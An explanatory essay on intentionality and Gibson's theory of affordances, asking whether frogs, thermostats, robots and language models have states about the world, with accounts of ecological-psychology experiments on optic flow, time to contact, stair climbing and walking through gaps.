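# Affordances, animal coping and the question of whether machines can be directed at the world

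## What does it mean for an animal or a machine to be in touch with the world?

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property that a thought, sentence or picture has when it is about something. A guidebook about Paris has this property, while the city itself does not. People clearly have thoughts about the things around them, but it is less clear what gives them such thoughts, and whether other animals or machines have anything similar.

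*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will jump at anything the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one. A dangled piece of meat easily fools the frog, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, something happens inside it between the light reaching its eye and its tongue shooting out. Is that something about the fly, about food, or only about a moving speck? And is it about any of these for the frog, or only for the biologist describing the frog?

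A thermostat switches on the boiler when a room cools. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that the same control mechanism, with different parts attached at either end, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism alone ties it to temperature. To the householder who set the dial, the position of the switch means that the room is warm or cold, but it is hard to see how it could mean anything to the thermostat.

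The last case is a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text and usually, with further training, to answer questions. A user asks which river runs through Paris, and the model answers "the Seine". The user reads a true statement about a city. To produce it, the network converted the question into numbers, transformed those numbers many times and converted the result back into text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks how a system that only processes tokens (fragments of text) and vectors (lists of numbers) could refer to anything.

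### Intentionality, content and error

Medieval philosophers coined the word "intentionality" from the Latin *intendo*, to aim or point at something. It has no special connection with intentions in the sense of plans. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the word in 1874 and claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and no physical phenomena do. Some philosophers have concluded from this that the mind cannot be the brain, but that view was far from generally accepted when Dennett and Haugeland surveyed the subject in *Intentionality* (1987).

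Dennett and Haugeland show that ordinary relations are a poor model for intentional ones, such as believing in something or wanting it. In their examples, nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but people have believed in Poseidon, and a person can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. Intentional relations also depend on how a person thinks of the object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. The same difficulty arises for animals and machines. A fly can act on a frog's eye only if there is a fly. If the frog can be in a state about a fly when no fly is there, then being about a fly is not the same as being caused by one.

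The content of a state is how the state represents the world, and it determines when the state is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends both on the weather and on the fact that the belief is about sunshine. A belief that today is hot might be false on the same day.

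Error is therefore central to the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. A state can get something right only if it could also get something wrong. Suppose an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past the frog, and the frog swallows it. If the frog's state was about food, the frog misrepresented the pellet. If the state was about a small moving thing, it was true, and the frog was merely unlucky that the thing wasn't nutritious. The frog does the same thing with the same result on both descriptions, so a theory of content has to say what, if anything, makes one of them correct.

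### Original and derived content

We must also ask for whom a state is about something, which requires distinguishing derived content from original content. The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people who know of him use those marks to talk about him. Without such people, the marks would not be about anything. Sentences, maps and charts have derived content, which comes from the people who make and use them. Original content is content that a system has in its own right. Many philosophers think some original content must exist, since derived content has to come from a source, and they usually locate it in minds.

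In an example that now looks prescient, Dennett and Haugeland consider an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people made for their own use. If we put its text into a computer and turn the index into a question-answering system, a naive user may have the impression of talking to someone. On this line of thought, the system is still a tool, with no goal except the artificial one of answering correctly. It still seems to be a tool if we give the computer goals that look more independent, such as beating a human at chess. Dennett and Haugeland call this theme persuasive but say it is not really an argument.

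Their main example is a coin-operated drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, Q. Occasionally a metal slug also puts it into Q, and the owner says the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, quarter-balboas also put it into Q, because for some years American mints struck them from the same stock as the quarter and a standard vending machine could not tell the two coins apart. But in Panama the machine's owners want balboas, so a balboa counts as a correct detection and an American quarter counts as a slug. The line between the machine's successes and its errors has moved because people now use it for a different purpose, even though nothing inside it has changed.

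The thermostat looks much the same. If someone puts a lamp beside it, the boiler shuts off even though the room is cold, and this is an error only because somebody wanted the room warm. That explanation is harder to apply to the frog, because nobody designed it or keeps it to detect flies. If its state can be wrong, the standard must come from something other than a user's wishes.

Researchers disagree about whether language models' words have meaning or represent the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that the words mean anything. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practice. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes seriously the possibility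 that a model trained on text represents real things.

Dennett rejects the distinction, or at least its usual use. He imagines a planet exactly like Earth except that it has "schmorses" in place of horses, animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones, carried there without knowing it, looks out of a window at a schmorse. He might now falsely believe that there is a horse outside, or truly believe that there is a schmorse. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle hold that there is a fact about what Jones's state means, whether or not any observer could find it out. Dennett thinks that the rules for interpreting Jones are the same as the rules for interpreting the drinks machine in Panama, and that no deeper fact settles what either one's state means. He gives a shopping list held in memory exactly the same status as one on paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia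 of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, part of his reason is that he regards supposedly original intentionality as itself a product of natural selection. If Dennett is right, it is a mistake to ask which machines have original content while taking for granted that people do.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a system is in touch with the world may mean that it behaves successfully, carries information about its surroundings, has states that can be true or false, or is conscious. People often offer evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

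Successful behaviour is the easiest to observe. The frog gets fed, the room warms up, and the user gets the right answer. Dennett defines belief in terms of behaviour. We can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and Dennett holds that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense. The strategy works on people and most mammals, on chess computers, and up to a point on clams. It also "predicts" that a lectern will not move, if we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we could already predict this without the strategy. Those who believe in original content reply that good prediction shows at most that it is useful to talk as if a system had beliefs.

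On the account that the philosopher Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, a device's state carries information about a condition if, as a matter of natural law, the device would not be in that state unless the condition held. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature. A compass needle carries information about where the North Pole is but not about the polar bears that live there, because no law ties the bears to the pole. Information of this sort is common, for example in fingerprints and in the spots on a sick child's face. In the strict sense, it cannot be false. If something other than fire can produce smoke, then smoke does not carry the information that there is a fire. This is why theories that build content out of such regularities have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation, a problem Crane (1998) reports in *Intentionality as the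 mark of the mental*.

Information is also less fine-grained than belief. If a law links electric current to a difference in voltage, a meter that indicates one also indicates the other. But a person who has never learned the law can believe that a current is flowing without having any belief about voltage.

A state that can be true or false must have content, and so it needs whatever makes error possible. The frog clearly has states that carry information about moving things, but to say that one of those states was mistaken about the pellet is a further claim.

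A creature is conscious, in the sense philosophers find most puzzling, if there is something it is like to be that creature, as when pain hurts it or colours look some way to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers would not expect a solution to the problem of intentionality to solve the problem of consciousness too. Searle and Galen Strawson, however, hold that intentionality depends on consciousness, so that a system with no possibility of conscious states would have no original content however well it performed. Dretske and Michael Tye instead try to explain conscious experience in terms of representation.

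The question here is what an animal or machine must have, beyond states that carry information about its surroundings, for some of those states to be right or wrong about them. Successful behaviour is relevant as evidence, and consciousness only where someone argues that content requires it.

### The proposal and its two forms

One answer draws on the work of a psychologist and a philosopher. The psychologist, James J. Gibson (1904–1979), was an American who studied vision and spent his later career at Cornell University. He held that animals pick up information already present in the light around them and do not have to construct a picture of the world from meaningless sensations. Much of what they perceive, he thought, is what their surroundings offer them, for good or ill. He called these offerings affordances.

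The philosopher John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) is about how "concepts mediate the relation between minds and the world", as quoted in the *Critical Notice* (1996) of the book. In "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*, McDowell describes perception in terms borrowed from Gibson and argues that a frog becomes informed about its environment, whereas the machinery inside the frog knows nothing. According to McDowell, it makes sense to say this of the frog because it competently inhabits its environment.

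A stronger thesis is that a state is about the world because it helps a creature cope with its environment. Coping means dealing successfully with one's surroundings, for instance by catching food and avoiding predators. On this thesis, helping a creature cope is what aboutness consists in, not merely what causes it. McDowell's essay does not explain aboutness in terms of usefulness for survival, so the thesis needs its own defence. The thesis covers only original content, so a guidebook to Paris is not a counterexample. The guidebook copes with nothing, but it is about Paris because of the people who write and read it.

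The thesis can take two forms, which have different consequences for machines. In its sufficient-condition form, any state that serves a creature's coping thereby has original content. In its necessary-condition form, a state has original content only if it serves a creature's coping. The frog's state meets the condition in both forms. If neither the thermostat nor the language model has a life to maintain, the necessary form denies original content to both, but the sufficient form leaves their status open, because it allows that a state could have original content for some other reason. Even if frogs have content because they cope, and thermostats do not cope, it does not follow that thermostats lack content. That conclusion requires the further premise that only coping can give a state content.

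The two forms are open to different counterexamples. The sufficient form would be refuted by something that helps a creature cope but is about nothing. Hearts and stomachs are obvious candidates, since they have biological functions but represent nothing, so a defender would have to restrict the thesis to states of a particular kind, perhaps those that guide behaviour. A counterexample to the necessary form would be original content without coping. Human beliefs about the number 7 or a battle long ago are the first candidates, since they may never help anyone stay alive. A defender can reply that such a belief still belongs to a creature that copes. This weakens the requirement, because the creature must cope but not every one of its contentful states has to help it do so. Even the weaker requirement excludes a machine that has no life to maintain. Neither form of the thesis settles whether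 a robot that must reach its charger before the battery runs down has such a life.

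## What are affordances?

Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". He used it in a 1966 book, wrote an essay on it in 1977 and explained it most fully in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). In that book's chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, he counts dangers as well as benefits among the things an environment offers an animal. For example, a chair offers a person somewhere to sit, and the edge of a cliff offers the danger of falling.

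### Surfaces, substances and the medium

Gibson begins his theory by describing the surroundings at the scale on which animals live. He divides them into a medium, substances and the surfaces between the two. The medium is air for land animals and water for fish. Animals move through it and breathe it, and light, sound and smells reach them through it. Substances such as rock, soil and wood are more solid, and animals mostly cannot move through them. A surface is the boundary where a substance meets the medium, and most activity happens there.

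Surfaces are different from the planes of geometry. In *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Gibson points out that a plane has two sides, no colour and no texture, and cannot be seen, whereas a surface has one side and a texture, and faces toward or away from the light. People can also bump into the edge of a table, unlike the line where two geometric planes meet.

A surface affords support to an animal if it is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also about knee-high, it affords sitting. A hut affords shelter because it has a roof to get underneath, walls that keep out wind and keep in heat, and a doorway. Warm-blooded animals need shelter because they die if they lose heat faster than they can produce it. Water affords drinking and washing. It stops a walker at the shore, but an insect can skitter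 across it, and any animal with lungs can drown in it.

Other animals offer the most. They move by themselves and may strike back when struck, so what one animal offers another depends on how the other responds. Gibson's examples are predator and prey, infant and mother, and buyer and seller.

### Relative to an animal, but still a fact

Suppose the ice on a pond can bear at most a hundred kilograms. A fox weighing six kilograms can trot across it, but a horse weighing five hundred will fall through. The ice affords support to the fox but not to the horse. Both results follow from the animals' weights and the strength of the ice, whatever the animals believe, so a fox that thinks the ice is too weak to hold it is wrong.

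The question "Does the ice afford support?" therefore has no answer until we say for whom, but once we do, the answer is an ordinary fact. Gibson concludes that an affordance cannot be measured as physicists measure things, but his examples don't seem to require so strong a claim. We can measure how much the ice can bear in kilograms, provided that we compare it with the animal's weight. Similarly, a hand can grasp an object only if two opposite sides are closer together than the hand can span, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

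Gibson says that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, or is both, and calls it "equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behavior". This is mostly puzzling because people use "subjective" both for what depends on someone's body and for what depends on someone's thoughts or feelings. Whether ice supports a fox depends on the fox's body, but not on what the fox thinks. *To see things is to perceive what they afford* stresses that, for Gibson, affordances are properties of things in the environment, not of the experience of seeing them.

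Gibson also uses affordances to explain the ecological idea of a niche. A habitat is where a species lives, while a niche has more to do with how it lives, and Gibson suggests that a niche is a set of affordances. A frozen pond, for example, is part of a fox's niche as a path and part of a duck's as a barrier. Gibson adds that there may be niches no animal has yet occupied, and that the environment existed before animals did. He held that all animals live in one environment, although it offers them different things, so a niche should not be confused with a private world inside an animal's head.

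### Meaning and value

According to the theories of perception that Gibson opposed, light gives us sensations of colour and form, and the mind then adds meaning to them, for instance from memory. Someone sees a brown shape and works out, however quickly, that it is for sitting on. Gibson thought that people ordinarily notice what a thing offers them first, and attend to its colour or exact shape only when they have a reason to, for example in a psychologist's experiment. He believed that infants also notice affordances first. We do not need to classify a thing to see what it offers. A person can see that the same stone could serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer without deciding what kind of object it "really" is.

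The values he has in mind are benefits and injuries, not feelings of pleasure added to a neutral perception of the world. Something harmful can still be pleasant, as when a poisonous berry tastes sweet.

Gibson suggests that the layout and composition of surfaces may make up what they afford. If so, to perceive the surfaces is to perceive what they afford. He calls this a radical hypothesis, and the step from perceiving surfaces to perceiving what they afford is doubtful as it stands. Someone can sit next to the Mad Strangler without realising it, and someone might see ice without seeing that it will hold their weight. Gibson also needs to claim that the light reaching the eye carries information about the affordance itself, and he says that whether it does is the central question for his theory.

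Kurt Koffka, one of the German Gestalt psychologists who influenced Gibson, noticed that a postbox seems to invite us to post a letter. He observed that it may draw us across the street when we have an important letter, but leave us indifferent when we don't (Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld, 2019, *The field and landscape of affordances*). Koffka explained this by distinguishing the geographical environment, which everyone shares, from the behavioural environment, which guides an individual's actions. Gibson thought this added a second, mental postbox to the real one. He held that there is only one postbox and that it affords posting letters whether or not anyone has a letter to post.

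But Gibson also specified that the box affords posting letters to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system. An identical metal box that nobody empties would not afford this. So the surfaces of the box cannot make up the affordance by themselves, whereas the strength of the ice and the weight of the fox are enough for the ice to afford the fox support. Gibson would presumably reply that the postal system is also part of the environment. That seems right, but it makes it much less obvious that one can see the affordance by looking at the box.

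### Existing, being perceived and inviting action

The ice can bear the fox whether or not the fox notices. If snow hides the ice, the fox may not perceive that it can cross. A fox that does perceive this may still have no reason to cross until a lame duck appears on the far side. People who write about affordances sometimes confuse whether an animal can do something, whether it perceives that it can, and whether it has a reason to. In design, for instance, where Donald Norman popularised the term in 1988, "affordance" often means only the uses that a product's appearance suggests.

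Gibson wrote that an affordance does not change when the observer's needs change, although he granted that a postbox may have a temporary special attraction for someone with a letter. Rob Withagen and colleagues thought he had made too little of this attraction. In *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), they argued that affordances can invite an animal to act, as well as making action possible, depending on how the animal and its environment are related. In *The Field of Invitations* (2023), Withagen distinguished affordances from invitations more sharply. He argued that affordances help us judge whether behaviour is adaptive and appropriate, but that we also need invitations to understand some behaviour.

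Kiverstein and colleagues make a similar division. They call everything an environment offers to those who share a way of living the "landscape" of affordances, and the part that currently draws an individual into action the "field". A football trainer may spot a gap between two defenders that the striker has missed. The gap already belongs to the landscape, and the trainer shouts to bring it into the striker's field. Diners at a restaurant could eat from a stranger's plate but usually feel no pull to do so. Gibson's theory alone does not explain why people act on so few of the possibilities around them.

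It is still disputed whether something can be an affordance if no animal could perceive it. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a post on a psychology blog, argues that an affordance exists only if there is information about it, and its author defends this in the comments with the example of friction. An animal often cannot tell in advance that the ground ahead is slippery, so on this view slipperiness may matter to action without being an affordance. A reader objected that this makes the claim true by definition. Gibson's text supports the objection. He treats the existence of affordances and the availability of information about them as separate questions, and one of his examples is an affordance for collision that the light did not reveal.

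### Four accounts of what an affordance is

Gibson did not settle what kind of thing an affordance is. *Perceiving Potentiality* calls him "somewhat evasive" about it, and Koutamanis (2025) sets out several definitions that ecological psychologists have since proposed. We can test the main ones on the frozen pond, using the fox and an imaginary forty-kilogram, four-legged robot that walks well but has no needs, so nothing is good or bad for it.

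The psychologist Michael Turvey proposed in 1992 that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment, meaning properties that show themselves only in the right circumstances, as salt's solubility does in water. *Affordances, Part 1* (2010) explains his reasoning. To plan a movement, an animal must perceive what it could do before it does it, so the possibility must already exist. Dispositions meet this condition, since salt is soluble before it touches water. They also come in pairs, because salt could not dissolve if water could not dissolve it. Turvey calls the animal's half of the pair an "effectivity". For a fox walking on ice, the affordance is the ice's capacity to bear a light walker, and the effectivity is the fox's being a light walker. When the two meet, a further property can appear, a fox standing on ice, which neither has alone.

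The comparison with salt fails in two places. First, Turvey requires that the combined system no longer have the original disposition. This is true of salt, which is no longer soluble once it has dissolved, but ice can still hold a fox while it is holding one. *Affordances, Part 1* defends Turvey's view overall but says it is unclear how this condition applies to action. Second, Turvey holds that a disposition always shows itself when its partner is present, but a fox may reach the edge of the pond and lie down. Turvey can reply that the partner is not fully present until the fox sets out, but then the explanation depends largely on the fox's decision.

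If affordances are dispositions, it is hard to see why the robot's lack of needs should matter. Its weight and gait match the strength of the ice as well as the fox's do. But ice can also hold up a stone, and nobody wants to say it affords the stone support in Gibson's sense. Turvey's definition excludes stones by requiring an organism, which also excludes the robot. The idea of a disposition doesn't explain this requirement, so the reason for it must come from somewhere else.

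Edward Reed's *Encountering the World* (1996) treats affordances as resources whose availability exerts selection pressure on animals. If ducks winter on an island in the pond, foxes that can tell strong ice from weak will eat better and drown less often, and over many generations foxes may become good at telling the difference. Reed's account explains why affordances can exist before any animals are able to use them, and why animals perceive so many of the affordances that matter to them. It explains cases without such a history less well. If the pond froze yesterday for the first time in ten thousand years, the ice would still hold the fox. Reed could answer that foxes have long faced selection for finding firm ground in general, and that the ice is one more instance.

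On Reed's view, the pond offers the robot nothing because the robot does not feed, breed or die. If a manufacturer built more copies of the robots that cross ice safely, that would be a kind of selection, but the ice would be a resource for the manufacturer rather than the robots.

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed that affordances are relations between an animal's abilities and features of its environment, as Koutamanis summarises it. Chemero later wrote of features of whole situations. Being taller than someone is a similar relation, which is real but which one person could not have alone. On the pond, the relation holds between ice of a certain strength and the fox's ability to walk on ice, so the affordance belongs to neither the ice nor the fox alone. Chemero distinguishes abilities from dispositions because abilities can fail. A fox does not lose its ability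 to walk by slipping, whereas salt that stayed solid in plain water would not be soluble.

Thomas Stoffregen also rejected Turvey's definition, partly because he thought it was hard to reconcile with the claim that animals perceive affordances directly. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), he treats affordances as properties of the animal and environment together.

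Chemero's account faces a difficulty because a relation needs both of its terms. If no animal had the ability to walk on ice, the ice would have nothing to be related to, yet Gibson allowed for niches that no animal has occupied. Chemero could include the abilities of possible animals, but then his view would be hard to distinguish from Turvey's. The robot has affordances on Chemero's account if "ability" means whatever a system can reliably do. However, Chemero understands abilities as functions that come from an animal's development or evolution, which leaves open whether a robot's design could take the place of that history.

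Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein start from the skills of a group. In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), they argue that an environment's affordances depend on the skills available in an animal's "form of life", and that human skills give us a very wide range of affordances. They take the phrase from Wittgenstein and use it for the regular ways in which a kind of animal, or a community, does things. In *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances* (2017), van Dijk and Rietveld observe that chairs play a part in human life but none in the life of a lion or an earthworm. Where people skate, a frozen pond affords skating, even to a visitor who has never tried it. This account handles the postbox better than the others do because it includes the postal system from the start.

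An account of affordances that begins with what people generally do has trouble with body weight. People regularly walk on frozen ponds, but ice that holds a lighter person may not hold a man who weighs 120 kilograms. Gibson's seat was knee-high for a particular person, and he noted that a child and an adult need seats of different heights. The account therefore also has to consider the individual's body.

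The robot has no form of life of its own, though it might take part in ours, for instance by carrying post across the pond. Kiverstein and colleagues hold that animals' needs and interests make some affordances stand out and invite action. Even if it took part in our form of life, a robot without needs or interests could have a landscape of available actions but no field of affordances that invite it to act. It would cross the ice only when someone instructed it to.

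Gibson's definition leaves the case unsettled because it combines what an animal can do with what is good or bad for it. The robot can stand on the ice. But if nothing is good or bad for the robot, falling through is bad only for its owner, and the ice offers the robot nothing "for good or ill".

### Mistakes about affordances

Animals sometimes get affordances wrong, and Gibson discusses two cases that involve glass. In the "visual cliff" experiment, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published in 1960, a sheet of glass strong enough to hold a crawling infant extended over a drop. Many of the infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it, although they could feel that it was solid. In the other case, an adult mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway, walks into it and gets hurt.

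Gibson explains both cases by the light reaching the person, which was like the light that would have come through empty air. As the adult approached the door, its frame spread outwards in his view just as the frame of an open doorway does, so he steered correctly towards the middle. He noticed nothing that indicated the glass, though Gibson remarks that a little dirt or a few highlights would have saved him. Gibson's general rule is that an animal perceives when it picks up information and misperceives when it picks up misinformation. For the door, he also says that the light did not specify the collision well enough. That would make the problem missing information rather than false information, and he doesn't choose between the two explanations. Similar mistakes can happen in nature, where quicksand looks like sand and poison ivy looks like ivy. Even so, Gibson maintains that animals can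 usually perceive the basic affordances of their environment without much learning.

Whether the glass door is also a case of misrepresentation depends on what perceiving is. According to Mace, in *James J. Gibson's Ecological Approach*, Gibson reserved the word "perception" for success. Mace and two colleagues added that perceiving, unlike believing, cannot be true or false, though it can serve an action well or badly. On that view, the man at the door had no false perception. He failed to perceive the glass, much as someone can fail to catch a ball. Yet Gibson also writes that the man mistook glass for air, which is how we describe someone who took things to be a way they were not. On the theory of affordances, walking into the door was a mistake because the door did not afford walking through. The theory does not settle whether the man was also in a state that represented the way as open.

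## How do animals perceive affordances, and does it take inference?

A fox at the edge of a frozen pond can test whether the ice will hold it by stepping onto it. To tell beforehand by looking, it needs the light from ice that will hold it to differ from the light from ice that won't. Theories that start from the image on the retina make this seem unlikely, because the image doesn't even settle how big a thing is or how far away. As Noe and Thompson note, a small table nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz concluded that perception is unconscious inference. On this view, which most psychologists of vision still held in Gibson's day, the brain combines the image with what it already knows to work out what is probably there.

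In *Direct Perception*, Michaels and Carello (1981) trace part of the problem to the habit of treating vision as a series of still pictures. A photograph of a moving car does not show whether the car is going forwards or backwards. Two photographs would, but only to someone who knows their order and remembers the first while looking at the second. Gibson thought that animals don't face this puzzle, because they look around and move about, and what reaches their eyes as they do so is far richer than a photograph.

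### The optic array and its invariants

In daylight, surfaces scatter light in all directions, so light reaches every point in the air from all around. At a point above the pond, more light arrives from the snow on the bank than from the tree trunks behind, with a sharp boundary between the two. Gibson called this structured light the optic array at that point. It exists whether or not an eye is there. As an animal walks, its eyes move through a series of such points, and the array changes in a pattern called optic flow.

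Gibson came upon optic flow during the Second World War, when he led research on testing and training pilots for the US Army Air Force. Warren (2021) recounts in *Information Is Where You Find It* that Gibson and his colleagues filmed landings from the nose of an aeroplane and traced how each point moved across the screen. All the points streamed outwards from the spot the plane was heading for, called the focus of expansion. Nearby things stream past faster than distant ones. For someone moving at speed V, a point at distance d and angle β from the direction of travel shifts across the view at V sin β / d radians a second. If a person walks at 1.5 metres a second, a post thirty degrees to one side shifts by about 14 degrees a second when it is three metres away, and by about 1.4 degrees a second when it is thirty metres away.

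Some features of the array stay the same while the rest of it changes, and Gibson called these invariants. Suppose someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground walks across a flat field towards a post 2.4 metres tall. The post takes up more of the view as the walker approaches, but the horizon always crosses it at the walker's eye height. From any distance, two thirds of the post are below the horizon and one third is above it, so the post is 1.5 times the walker's eye height. Warren calls this the horizon ratio. If α is the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the post, and γ the angle from the horizon up to its top, the ratio is (tan α + tan γ) / tan α. At eight metres the two tangents are 0.2 and 0.1, and at four metres they are 0.4 and 0.2, so the ratio is 1.5 at both distances.

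Gibson's followers say that a pattern in the light specifies a state of the environment when the pattern corresponds by law to that state alone. These laws depend on where an animal lives as well as on optics. For example, the horizon ratio works because gravity keeps both walkers and posts on the ground, and it would fail for a post hanging from a balloon.

One of Warren's examples of such dependence is electrical rather than light-based. The African fish *Gnathonemus petersii* surrounds itself with a weak electric field, and nearby objects cast a kind of electrical shadow on its skin. The shadow is wider when an object is bigger or farther away. For most objects, however, the ratio of the shadow's steepest slope to its peak strength depends only on distance, and the fish uses this ratio to judge how far away they are. A perfect metal sphere is an exception. At three centimetres it produces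 the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres, and the fish treats the two as equally far away. This error does the fish no harm because it hardly ever encounters metal spheres.

*Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* sums up why Gibson's followers think that invariants make inference unnecessary. If an invariant corresponds lawfully to the property that produces it, an animal that detects the invariant is thereby aware of the property. The claim covers only properties that animals do perceive. Warren holds that some pattern, however complex, must specify each of these properties, and that researchers must find it.

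Researchers also have to show that animals respond to optic flow. Warren and his colleagues asked people in virtual-reality headsets to walk to a target, and shifted the flow so that its focus of expansion lay ten degrees to one side of the direction they were actually walking. People who steered by keeping the focus of expansion on the target would follow a straight path, while people who walked towards where the target appeared would follow a curved one. With a single target in the dark, they took the curved path. Their paths straightened as the experimenters added textured surfaces, and were straightest in a forest of poles. People therefore seem to use both methods, relying more on flow when there is more of it, although other laboratories have found a smaller role for flow. Flow also helps people adapt. In an experiment that Brown University (2007) describes, walkers took an average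 of three tries to walk straight to a doorway with optic flow, and twenty to walk straight to a lone target without it.

### Time to contact

An animal in the path of a moving object mostly needs to know how soon the object will arrive. Suppose a ball s metres wide is d metres from the eye and approaches at a steady v metres a second. As long as the ball looks small, it takes up an angle of about s/d radians, and this angle grows by about sv/d² radians a second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels out the width and leaves d/v, the time until the ball arrives.

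A ball that takes up 2 degrees of an animal's view and is growing by 0.5 degrees a second will therefore arrive in 4 seconds. It might be 35 centimetres wide, ten metres away and moving at 2.5 metres a second, or it might be twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast. The angle and its rate of growth are the same in both cases, and so is the arrival time. An animal that responds to the ratio of the two, which researchers call tau, can therefore get out of the way without working out the ball's size, distance or speed. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* calls the theory built on tau probably the first empirical success of the search for specifying patterns. The same approach has also helped explain catching. *Ecological Entomology* explains that an animal running to intercept a flying object can tell from the object's vertical acceleration in its view whether it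 is running fast enough to reach the right place in time.

Tau gives the right time to contact only if the object stays the same size, moves at a constant speed and comes straight towards the eye. A falling stone speeds up, so tau overestimates the time left. Suppose a stone is dropped from twenty metres above someone's upturned face, with gravity taken as ten metres per second squared. After one second it has fallen five metres and is moving at ten metres a second, with fifteen metres to go. Tau is then 1.5 seconds, but the stone will arrive in one second.

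People do not rely on tau alone, either. The psychologist Patricia DeLucia showed observers simulations of a small object approaching from nearby and a large one approaching from further off. Observers tended to judge that the large object would arrive first, even when the small one would. The large object's apparent size evidently influenced them, although size does not specify time of arrival.

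Ecological psychologists disagree about how to treat such cues. According to *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty*, some require a pattern to correspond one-to-one with its source, while others accept a pattern that only makes its source likely, as smoke makes fire likely. The looser requirement fits what animals do, but it weakens the case against inference, because detecting such a pattern is not the same as detecting its source.

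### Stairs, gaps and slopes

Whether someone can dodge a ball depends on both how long the ball takes to arrive and how fast that person moves, so the arrival time alone is not an affordance. Experiments on affordances therefore have to compare different bodies as well as different surroundings.

In 1984 William Warren asked short and tall people which stairs they could climb. Both groups judged steps climbable up to 0.88 of their leg length, as Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) report. Warren measured leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height, according to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability*. The limit would be about 70 centimetres for someone with 80-centimetre legs and about 84 for someone with 95-centimetre legs. A mechanical model of the climbing body predicted the 0.88 limit. People also preferred the step height that took them the least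 energy to climb, which Warren measured separately.

Leg length is only a rough guide to what a person can climb. To predict the limit for older adults, researchers had to add leg strength and flexibility to the model. The stair experiments also did not establish which pattern in the light people were using. Other researchers have since run similar studies on whether people can tell which balls they can catch and which ditches they can cross, as *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* recounts.

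In a 1987 study, Warren and Suzanne Whang looked for the pattern in how people walk through gaps. They first asked large and small adults to walk naturally through openings of various widths. The large adults began to turn their shoulders at wider openings than the small adults did, but both groups began at about 1.3 times their shoulder width. In the next experiment, large and small adults looked at openings with one eye from five metres away and said whether they could walk straight through. Both groups put the limit at 1.16 times shoulder width, and they did the same when they used both eyes while walking from seven metres away to five. Someone with shoulders 40 centimetres wide would therefore begin to turn at 52 centimetres, but would judge that they could walk straight through openings as narrow as about 46. Warren suggests that the slight difference in instructions may explain the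 discrepancy.

The last experiment tested whether people rely on the horizon ratio, which gives the width of an opening, as well as the height of a post, as a multiple of eye height. A person's eyes are about four times as high as their shoulders are wide, so an opening 1.16 shoulders wide is 0.29 eye heights wide. Without telling the observers, the experimenters raised the floor on the far side of the viewing screen. This brought the foot of each opening closer to the horizon, which made the observer's eye height appear lower and each opening wider relative to it. People who rely on the horizon ratio should then accept narrower openings, and the observers did. Their limit was 0.29 of the apparent eye height with the raised floor and 0.28 of their real eye height with the flat one. For someone whose eyes are at 1.6 metres, raising the floor by 30 centimetres would lower the limit to about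 38 centimetres, which is narrower than their shoulders.

The raised-floor experiment is good evidence that people see openings in proportion to their own bodies, using eye height as the scale. But it is not evidence that the brain does this without computation. Suppose the brain estimated an opening's width in centimetres from the horizon and a stored value for eye height, then compared that width with a stored value for shoulder width. Short and tall people would still have the same limit in proportion to their shoulders, and the raised floor would still mislead them.

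The light does not specify how wide the observer's shoulders are, either. Warren answers that people calibrate what they see by walking through gaps, and may have to recalibrate when they put on a backpack. Calibration need not involve storing a fact about one's shoulders, but it is a lasting change that affects what a person sees later, and a defender of inference will naturally describe it as knowledge of one's body. In August 2025, *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* restated the view that animals control movement through direct contact with information in their surroundings, with no representation in between. The gap experiments are equally consistent with this view and its denial.

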